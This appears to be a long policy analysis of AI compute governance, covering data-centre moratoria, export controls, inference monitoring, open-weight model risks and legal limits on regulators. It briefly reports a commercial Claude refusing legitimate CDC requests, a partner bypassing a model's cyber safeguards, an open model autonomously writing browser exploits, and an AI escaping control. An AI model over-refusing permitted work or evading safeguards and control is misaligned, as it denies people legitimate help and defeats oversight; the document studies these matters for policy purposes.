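Companies wanted to be in Singapore badly enough to accept its efficiency standards in return. The federal bill relies on the same kind of bargaining, but its conditions go far beyond efficient cooling, and Congress, rather than the companies, would have to meet them.

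| Measure | Size limit | What it stops | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's order | 50 megawatts | Discretionary state environmental permits | When the state finishes its review |
| New York's bill (not signed) | 20 megawatts | Certain permits for large sites | After one year |
| Maine's bill (vetoed) | 20 megawatts | New data centres | November 2027 |
| Federal bill (proposed) | None for sites running AI at scale | Building and upgrading | When Congress passes a law ending it |
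| Singapore's pause | None announced | New data centres on state land | Ended in January 2022 |

### Whether a pause can replace oversight

Supporters mainly argue that they need time. Sanders told Long and Webb that slowing down would let people understand what AI will do to the economy, privacy and children's mental health, as well as the "existential threats". McGovern and his colleagues add that data centres already raise energy costs and pollute air and water, so these harms continue while people wait for evidence.

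In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, call for holding companies accountable instead of relying on a halt to construction.

A ban on new data centres would not restrict AI that is already running, because every existing chip would stay in use. Developers could still train frontier models at Colossus 2, and building permits would not require anyone to test those models.

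AI would also keep improving during a halt because algorithms would keep getting better, but progress would probably be slower. Suppose a halt keeps a company's research compute flat for a year in which it would otherwise have doubled. In the Greenblatt model described earlier, with the same labour, the company's software progress at the end of that year would run at 0.5^0.45, or about 73 percent, of the speed it would have reached without the halt.

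The effect of a local or state pause depends largely on whether chips or buildings are in shorter supply. If chips are scarcer, those meant for a blocked site in New York go to Ohio instead, and the country's total compute barely changes. If companies have chips but not enough sites with power, each blocked site delays the use of those chips. The long grid queues, and SpaceXAI's decision to install turbines across a state line, suggest that sites with power are scarce in the United States.

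Moving a project also takes time, so displacement and delay can happen together. As an illustration, suppose a state blocks 1,000 megawatts of projects. Developers move 800 megawatts elsewhere and open six months late, and the other 200 megawatts wait out a one-year pause:

- 800 megawatts × 0.5 years = 400 megawatt-years
- 200 megawatts × 1 year = 200 megawatt-years
- The total of 600 megawatt-years would run about 430,000 H100s for a year, enough for 54 training runs of 10^26 FLOP

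A moratorium can postpone a large amount of computing, but the state cannot choose which computing is postponed. The moratorium could delay a hospital's software as easily as a frontier model. Companies short of capacity might also cut services to customers before they cut research.

Turner Lee and West's argument is weaker against the federal bill, because its sponsors want the halt to produce oversight, including government approval before release, rather than to substitute for oversight. The main difficulty is political, since a coalition with enough votes to stop all construction over a president's veto could probably pass an AI safety law without a halt.

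Sanders's approach has one advantage over trying to pass an AI safety law directly. People who worry about electricity bills, water, jobs or loss of control over AI can all support a halt to construction, even if they could not agree on the text of a law. But they would want different things in exchange for ending the halt. If Congress settled the complaints about bills and water first, many of them might let construction resume before any AI safety law had passed.

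## Finding what infrastructure controls miss

No moratorium can affect a model that people have already downloaded. Export licences, grid rules and building permits work only if dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware in places a government can find. A regulator should keep checking whether it still does, because that can change without anyone breaking a rule.

### How governments could lose their hold

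*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. Barnett sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to undo. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has in mind a regime like the institute's draft treaty on large training runs.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
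|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
| Training thresholds | | Training spreads over many small sites; limits on research fail | Better algorithms; new methods, including running models for longer |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can survive without human help |
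| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between states change | |

The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and they matter most in combination. Barnett rates a government's refusal to admit foreign inspectors as reversible, since a later government could let them in. But without inspections, limits on research may fail, because nobody can rule out a secret programme. If they do, the research lowers the compute that a dangerous model needs, until somebody trains one on a cluster too small to attract attention. Admitting the inspectors by then would not undo the damage.

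By Barnett's count, eight of the other fourteen pathways can lead directly to someone training a dangerous model. He most wants to prevent this training, because deleting the model afterwards would not reassure anyone. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves snapshots along the way. A developer could easily keep one, and there is no way to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

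Barnett's broad definition of a dangerous model includes models that could substantially help to build a more dangerous successor, or that someone could modify to do so. Developers already use AI for a growing share of their own research, so a government that adopted this definition might decide that it was already too late to rely on prevention alone.

Barnett admits that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. But this advice gives governments no way to judge when they have done enough. Some of the early measures also have drawbacks. For example, he would limit direct chip sales to small buyers and steer them towards cloud services, which would give the big cloud companies even more of the market.

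A regulator can at least measure the trends. Barnett's analysis suggests several checks, which it could repeat every few months:

- How many AI chips can nobody account for? The number matters more than the percentage. If 10 percent of a million chips are missing, that is 100,000, but 5 percent of four million is 200,000.
- How many companies and countries can make advanced chips?
- Can hired testers defeat the monitoring equipment?
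- What is the smallest cluster on which someone has trained a model with a particular dangerous ability?
- How few chips can run such a model once it exists?
- How long does it take for an open-weight model to match the best closed one?

Spreading training over many small sites weakens any rule based on site size. Smuggling and growing Chinese chip production affect the first two checks.

### A finished model on a few chips

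Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's general index in May 2026. It has about a trillion parameters. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives enough detail to work out what one copy needs:

- 1 trillion parameters × half a byte each = 500 gigabytes
- 13.4 terabytes of memory in one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks ÷ 72 = about 186 gigabytes a chip
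- 500 ÷ 186 = 2.7, so three of these chips can hold the model

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so seven would be enough. A standard eight-chip server would have 140 gigabytes left over, which could hold the working data for about 500 conversations of 8,000 tokens each, though responses might be slow.

No law described so far sets a size limit anywhere near this low, and even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require registration only above 16 H100s.

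Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, is larger. It came out in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). If each parameter also takes half a byte, one copy needs 18 H100s, just over the treaty's limit. Larger models therefore help a regulator a little, but the three servers needed to hold 18 H100s are still easy to hide.

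How much this matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. Epoch AI found that they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026. The gap is somewhat wider in hacking ability. AISI, the British government's institute for testing AI, put GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, four to seven months behind. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a gap of six to seven months for its successor, GLM-5.3.

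Estimates of the lag also depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate is probably closer to the truth. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also concluded that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

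AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models, so the gap narrowed while American export controls were in force. This trend is worrying for supporters of chip controls, though the controls may have kept the gap from narrowing further.

Regulators can use the lag to prepare. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A lag of four to seven months implied that a similar model would become available for anyone to download between August and November. That forecast was roughly right, at least on Epoch AI's separate measure, by which GLM-5.3 in mid-October was about as capable as the best closed models had been in March or April.

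Software developers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an offline test in which GLM-5.3 did this without human help for six recent versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. It built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers could not get it to do the same to Chrome.

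If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, $1,000 pays for an eight-chip server for about two and a half days, or 500 chip-hours. A cloud provider that investigates only customers using hundreds of thousands of chip-hours would not notice a job that small. The most direct defence is for software companies to deliver fixes to users faster, which doesn't involve controlling chips.

Success in a test does not show harm to the public. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos detected no rise between June and September in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. However, a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies, and it may be too early to see an effect.

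Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic, counters that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The same article reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk do not yet cover open ones. Regulators could close that gap by testing each leading open-weight model on release, or earlier if the developer agrees. They could not recall a model that failed, but they could warn the people who needed to prepare.

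### Running a model for longer

Besides reasoning for longer on each answer, a model can try the same problem many times, which is especially useful when the user can tell which attempt worked. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time therefore has an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

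Repeated attempts at the same problem suit hacking, because an attacker finds out immediately whether an attack works. They help less where checking an answer takes weeks in a laboratory. Real attempts are also not fully independent, since a model that misunderstands a problem once may do so every time.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order attach no duties to inference. He suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24 if the user uses more compute for each answer. He examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, and finds that commercial products already provide the technical basis for 15 of them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon hold much of the useful evidence in their billing records.

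| Record | What it could show | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in and out of each request | An account doing an unusual amount of work | Does not show what the work is for |
| Tokens the model spends on reasoning | Someone buying extra ability through long computation | Many harmless problems need this too |
| Account identity and request logs | Who is responsible | OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can opt out |
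| Region that handled the request | Use across borders | Shows where the provider sent the request, not which chip ran it |
| Energy used by each request | An independent check on the token counts | None of the four companies offers it |

A regulator could, for instance, ask providers to report any customer whose reasoning tokens rose tenfold in a month. The provider could then ask what the customer was doing, and slow or suspend the account if necessary. This would be cheap but would intrude more on privacy than monitoring training does, because it involves individual users' requests.

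Ansari's ratings assume that the provider cooperates and that the user has limited skill. He rates none of the 20 mechanisms as adequate against a state that runs the model itself. His ratings also exclude models that people run on their own computers. Someone with a copy of Kimi K2.6 on a private server can run it on one problem for a month, and no provider will have a record.

### Learning from another model's answers

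A regulator who looks only at a distilled model's own training run will see a modest amount of compute and may underestimate what the model can do. The provider of the larger model it learned from is a better place to look, because whoever trains the distilled model has to request answers from the larger one.

Limits on individual accounts are unlikely to be enough. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on AI, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. Suppose a rival developer wants a million answers of 1,000 tokens each:

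- 1 million answers × 1,000 tokens = 1 billion tokens
- 1 billion ÷ 5 million = 200 accounts for one day
- 200 × $300 = $60,000

None of the 200 accounts would look busier than a hard-working engineer's. Providers would have to identify accounts that share an owner or send similar requests, then compare findings with other providers. Identity checks on large cloud customers would not help much, because these accounts rent no chips.

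Regulators can watch for new models that perform much better than their training compute would suggest. Distillation or a better algorithm could explain such a result, and either would mean that the compute threshold had become a worse guide to ability.

### Small models with a narrow purpose

Some specialised models need so little compute that they would be hard to find even during training. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 29 H100s drawing about 40 kilowatts could complete a run of 10^23 FLOP, more than AlphaFold 2 took, in 100 days. With 16 H100s, which the draft treaty would not require their owner to register, the same run would take six months.

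AlphaFold 2 is a very useful scientific tool. The concern is that a model of similar size, trained on different biological data, could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Compute controls would not stop that person, though controls on materials and laboratory equipment still might.

In October 2026 Epoch AI found that 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledged using language models, and slightly more acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold. A compute limit low enough to catch dangerous models would therefore burden a lot of ordinary science. Barnett's plan would allow training runs that are small or have a narrow and safe purpose. An inspector would have to judge whether the purpose was safe, and could not do so by counting chips or operations.

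A regulator could go further than Biden's lower threshold for biology models and select models of any size by the sensitivity of their data or by what they predict. It would have to rely on research funders, universities and journals to learn of these models, because metering power use would not reveal them. Screening synthetic DNA orders works even if nobody knows that the model exists.

Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that people can remove an open model's guardrails, including those meant to restrict help with biology. A regulator should therefore test open general-purpose models both with and without their guardrails.

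### Whether large-scale use still needs large data centres

Supporters of infrastructure controls can reply that one copy of a model does limited harm, and that serving the public or replacing much of the workforce with AI agents still takes many chips. Epoch AI's figures support this for the most capable models, but much less for cheaper ones.

Ordinary chat needs little hardware or power. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 could produce about 400,000 tokens a second. At 35 tokens a second per user, which is faster than most people read, one rack can serve about 11,000 people at once. A million simultaneous users would need about 90 racks and roughly 10 megawatts.

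Agents' power use is harder to estimate because they work through much longer texts. Epoch AI calculates that the same chips produce only a fortieth as much output when each request contains 128,000 tokens instead of 8,000. On that basis, a million agents would need about 400 megawatts. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI systems, replays the work of real coding agents with the usual efficiency techniques switched on. Nvidia reports that its GB300 racks ran 61,400 agents per megawatt in this test, using the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that rate, a million agents would need only about 16 megawatts.

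The best closed models need much more. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate what the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the answer is 1.9 billion agents, which could work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. With today's most capable models, the agents could match only 140 million to 700 million employees. The difference gives a rough idea of the hardware each agent takes:

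- 8 billion ÷ 1.9 billion = 4.2 employees' hours for each agent
- 140 million to 700 million ÷ 4.2 = 33 million to 167 million agents
- 1.9 billion ÷ those numbers = 11 to 57 times as much hardware for each agent

A million agents using the best models would therefore need about 190 to 930 megawatts, if the 16-megawatt figure for DeepSeek is right.

| Activity | Approximate hardware or power | Size limits it would reach |
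|---|---|---|
| One copy of Kimi K2.6 | Seven H100s, 10 kilowatts | None |
| 11,500 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro | 200 GB300s, 0.2 megawatts | The American export rule, if they serve Chinese companies |
| A million agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 megawatts | Ireland's grid policy and EU energy reporting, but not New York's or Texas's rules |
| A million agents on the best closed models | 190 to 930 megawatts | All of the American electricity and permit limits |

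A government can therefore still control who runs the best models on a huge scale. By Epoch AI's count, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, which also helps Washington. But a criminal group or a small state might need only a few thousand agents, rather than a million, for a serious hacking campaign, and those would fit in a few server racks.

The second row of the table also shows a weakness in how export rules measure chips. The American limit of 12,000,000 TPP allows a data centre about 200 GB300s or 760 of the older H200s. The rule treats these as equal, but Nvidia's figures imply that the GB300s could run 11,500 agents and the H200s only about 1,060, an elevenfold difference. Nvidia has an interest in making its new chips look good, but Li found the same trend worldwide in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The world's capacity to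 run agents grew 4.6-fold, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Regulators who want to limit large-scale use should therefore count how many agents a data centre can run as well as how many operations its chips can perform.

A shortage of chips would strengthen governments' hold on the biggest services. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing only 3.4-fold. In one sign of strain, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within 48 hours of releasing Kimi K3 because it was running out of compute, according to 智东西's *2亿Agent即将上线，AI计算底座如何接住这场洪流？一场大会给你讲透了* (2026).

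Epoch AI expects a shortage to push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper models. Some of those will run on hardware that no regulator counts. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

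## Keeping the regulator's power within limits

Infrastructure controls can also do harm when they work. A government that knows where every large cluster is and can cut it off can stop a dangerous training run, but it could also use that power against a critic or an ally.

### Privacy, secrets and concentrated power

Cloud customers expect their provider not to read their work, and government reports on who rents which chips could reveal a company's plans. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that individuals have little to fear as long as the rules cover only large AI clusters. In 2022, roughly one in 400,000 chips produced was a data-centre AI chip. But a threshold that only giant companies reach today will cover more of the industry as computing power grows. If developers learned to train models on linked gaming chips, a regulator would have to monitor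 hardware in people's homes or rely on other kinds of rules.

The information a regulator collects could also leak. Developers keep the amount of compute behind their best models secret, sometimes from most of their own staff, because a competitor could use the figure to estimate the cost of matching them. Cloud companies say little about the location and capacity of their data centres. Epoch AI has located almost half of the world's AI compute despite this secrecy, but a government chip registry would put far more detail in one place, where spies could steal it.

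Sastry and colleagues also worry about concentrated power. Companies could persuade officials to use the controls against competitors, and a government could use them to suppress dissent. Some proposed safeguards create their own problems. Requiring several parties to approve each large training run would prevent a developer from acting recklessly alone, but it would also let any party block research for its own reasons. An off switch built into chips would give hackers, or an AI system that had escaped control, a way to disable computers that people depend on.

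### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Two weeks later, the department allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). The public regained access to Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

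David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards against building cyber weapons and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. If so, a cloud company had already helped the government police a developer, without any rules on how to do so.

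Outsiders could not judge who was right because Commerce had acted by confidential letter and had not published a standard that Anthropic had to meet. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented and suggested that Commerce publish the threat it saw and the steps that would resolve it. According to CEPA, a think tank, both the American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

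Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

### Five guardrails

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails for compute controls. Existing rules meet some of them in part.

| Guardrail | Rule that partly meets it | Where rules fall short |
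|---|---|---|
| Leave out small-scale and non-AI computing | The November 2026 export rule starts at about 760 H100s | Electricity and building rules also cover data centres without AI chips |
| Protect privacy | The EU publishes energy figures only for groups of data centres | Chips that prove compliance without revealing the work are not ready |
| Act in advance only against harms too large to repair | Biden's order aimed its reporting duties at very large training runs and computing clusters, and at specialised biology models | The November rule sets the same limit for a Chinese drug company as for a weapons laboratory |
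| Review the rules at least once a year | California's Department of Technology will advise on SB 53's definitions from 2027 | Only the legislature can change them |
| Provide legal safeguards, such as public comment, appeals and protection for whistleblowers | SB 53 protects whistleblowers | The November rule took effect before public comments were due, and the June order had no public process |

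A method from nuclear inspection could help protect privacy. An "information barrier" shows inspectors just enough about a warhead to confirm that a country is keeping to a treaty. An equivalent for AI might show a regulator only whether a training run had complied with the rules.

Frequent review can conflict with legal safeguards, because an agency that can update its rules quickly can also change them arbitrarily. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced by press release that it was dropping the AI Diffusion Rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, later decided that the press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect (Congressional Record, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury warned that companies that had relied on the announcement faced some legal risk, because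 the government has five years to bring an export case.

### What American law allows

Congress has not given any federal agency general authority over computing inside the United States. Agencies have to rely on laws written for other purposes:

- **The Export Control Reform Act** covers technology that leaves the country or that someone releases to a foreigner. It mostly does not apply to an American company training a model for American customers on chips it already owns.
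- **The Defense Production Act** lets the president make sure that critical technology is available for defence, as the Mercatus Center explains. Biden used it to require reports on large training runs. Its purpose fits an order to supply AI better than an order to stop developing it.
- **The International Emergency Economic Powers Act** lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners in an emergency, but exempts "informational materials". In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

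A federal licence for domestic training runs would therefore almost certainly need a new law.

Even the Export Control Reform Act may not have covered the June order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long treated cloud computing as outside its rules, and in 2016 it said potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

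BIS has a rule on releases to foreigners inside the country, but it does not apply the rule to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This weakens any argument by Commerce that its order is justified because access lets foreign companies distil the model. Commerce also relied on a provision about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet its order covered foreigners from every country.

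Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible for model weights and perhaps for some dangerous answers, but much less clear for all remote use. The House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the legal question. The November rule largely avoids that question by attaching conditions to chips.

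In 2024, the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision gave companies a general advantage in court by ending the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) examines the decision's effect on export controls, which may be limited because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of BIS's work from the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review. A challenger generally has to show that BIS exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

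Licensing also gives a government a way to raise money. When President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, he asked for 25 percent in return. The Export Control Reform Act bans fees connected with licence applications, and the Constitution bans taxes on exports. The administration instead charges an import tariff when the chips enter the United States for a security review before going on to China. The Congressional Research Service considers the tariff's legality debatable. If courts uphold it, the government will have a financial reason to approve exports that it restricts on security grounds.

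### Inspections and the right to privacy

Monitoring inside the United States raises different legal questions. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would check chips, why companies should trust them and how they would keep the results safe. They would let software on a chip collect limited information, such as whether a run had passed a threshold or snapshots of the model's weights, but not the training data. The snapshots would be sensitive, since anyone who stole the weights could run the model. Collecting a hash of each snapshot instead would reveal much less.

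Bernabei and colleagues expect some companies to resist. In 2016 Apple fought an FBI demand to help open a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI then paid someone else to break into the phone before a court could decide whether Apple had to help. A company told to add monitoring software to its chips could raise similar objections. But the largest AI developers had already promised to report some safety information voluntarily, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked for an international agency to check compute.

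The Supreme Court has since strengthened privacy rights over records that companies hold. In *Chatrie v. United States*, on 29 June 2026, it ruled 6–3 that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location records from a technology company (WilmerHale, *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, 2026). It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in that case was reasonable (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026).

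*Chatrie* probably does not prevent the government from keeping a chip registry. A company's chip numbers reveal little about anyone's private life, whereas phone locations can show where a person worships or sees a doctor. The decision matters more for records of individual users.

### Punishing a developer

Two court cases about government purchasing give some guidance on what would happen if officials used control over AI against a critic. Anthropic had refused to let the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late February and early March 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. In the same period, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

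On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. The government had largely backed away from its argument that Anthropic could secretly interfere with Claude after delivery, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which made little sense if he believed the company was a saboteur.

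A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September. It voted two to one to uphold a separate decision to exclude Claude from the department's supply chain under a 2018 procurement law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk covered by that law.

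The rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand. Lin accepted that the department could choose its suppliers, but not that it could punish a critic by cutting off unrelated business. A regulator that withheld chips or electricity from a critic would probably face similar objections. However, Anthropic had to wait six months for Lin's final ruling, and a smaller company might not survive that long without computing power.

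### Countries with few chips

Most countries can regulate how people use AI, but have little control over the hardware it runs on. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty") distinguishes between having data centres on a country's territory, owning the companies that run them, and making the chips inside. The study covers nine American, Chinese and European cloud providers that together have about 70 percent of the world market. Of the providers' 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, linked data centres), 132 had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. These 132 regions were in 33 countries. In 24 of the countries, the chips were suitable for training models, while the other nine had only hardware for running them.

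| | United States | China | Europe | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud regions on its territory | 26 | 22 | 27 (EU only) | 57 |
| AI cloud regions run by its companies | 87 | 39 | 6 | Not studied |

The ownership figures come from The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. The study leaves out smaller local providers and counts regions without measuring their size. The United States has a fifth of the regions but has received 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, while China has about 10 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

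Building data centres at home does not necessarily give a government control over them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects by number and 48 percent by value, though these figures are rough because more than half of the projects had no identifiable operator. International law lets a state regulate its own companies abroad, so the US government could order an American operator to report on or cut off a customer in another country.

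Foreign governments had objected to American power over AI even before the June order. France's AI Commission said Biden's 2023 order would reinforce American dominance by slowing foreign development. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports new calls for countries to build their own technology after Anthropic withdrew its models. Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was probably about security and not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. But a European company that lost access for 18 days would have had the same problem whatever Washington's motive.

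Countries have responded in different ways. The United Arab Emirates excluded Chinese technology in return for access to Nvidia and Microsoft products. Lacina Koné of Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, says the continent is open to any supplier that can deliver chips. Brazil is the only South American country with AI chips in the cloud regions studied, and is funding more computing of its own. Advanced chips sent to Brazil have also needed American licences since November.

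Countries without chips may have other sources of bargaining power, such as critical minerals, cheap energy or a large market. But Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that a country may be able to use this leverage only once before suppliers look elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* says that buying a "sovereign" cloud service from Nvidia or Microsoft often just changes the form of dependence.

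An international agency could share control more widely, but creating one would take time. Bernabei and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded about eleven years after the United States first proposed international control of nuclear material.

### What rules on use cost

Any country can regulate how AI is used on its territory, however few chips it has. But rules on use can intrude more on individuals than rules on chips. A regulator might learn from a chip registry that a company has 10,000 H100s in Malaysia, and from a chatbot's logs that someone asked about an abortion or a political protest.

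The June order in effect regulated use, although it relied on export law. Anthropic would have had to check every user's nationality to obey it without withdrawing the models from everyone. Age limits raise a similar problem, because a service may have to identify adults to exclude children.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie* may give chatbot users some protection. The digital-rights group EFF says the Court recognised that records created by the apps on a user's phone are the user's "own". Courts could extend this to chatbot conversations, in which case police would normally need a warrant to get them. But the constitutional right restrains the government, so it would not stop a company from choosing to scan its customers' messages. A law requiring companies to scan them would be a harder case.

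Rules on use can also restrict speech. A ban on making sexual images of real people without their consent protects a clear victim and has a fairly clear boundary, but a ban on "harmful" or "misleading" answers would give officials much more control over what people can read and write. American courts would probably examine such a ban more strictly than a limit on the number of chips a company can buy.

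Companies that fear penalties may block legitimate requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency, until Anthropic adjusted the agency's access. A large agency can get a company to fix such a mistake, but a student or a small laboratory may not be able to.

How much a rule intrudes on privacy depends on whom the regulator has to watch. A regulator can enforce a lending rule by inspecting a bank's records of its decisions, which the bank needs to keep anyway. But to find one person using a chatbot to design a pathogen, someone has to monitor the questions of millions of people who are doing nothing wrong.
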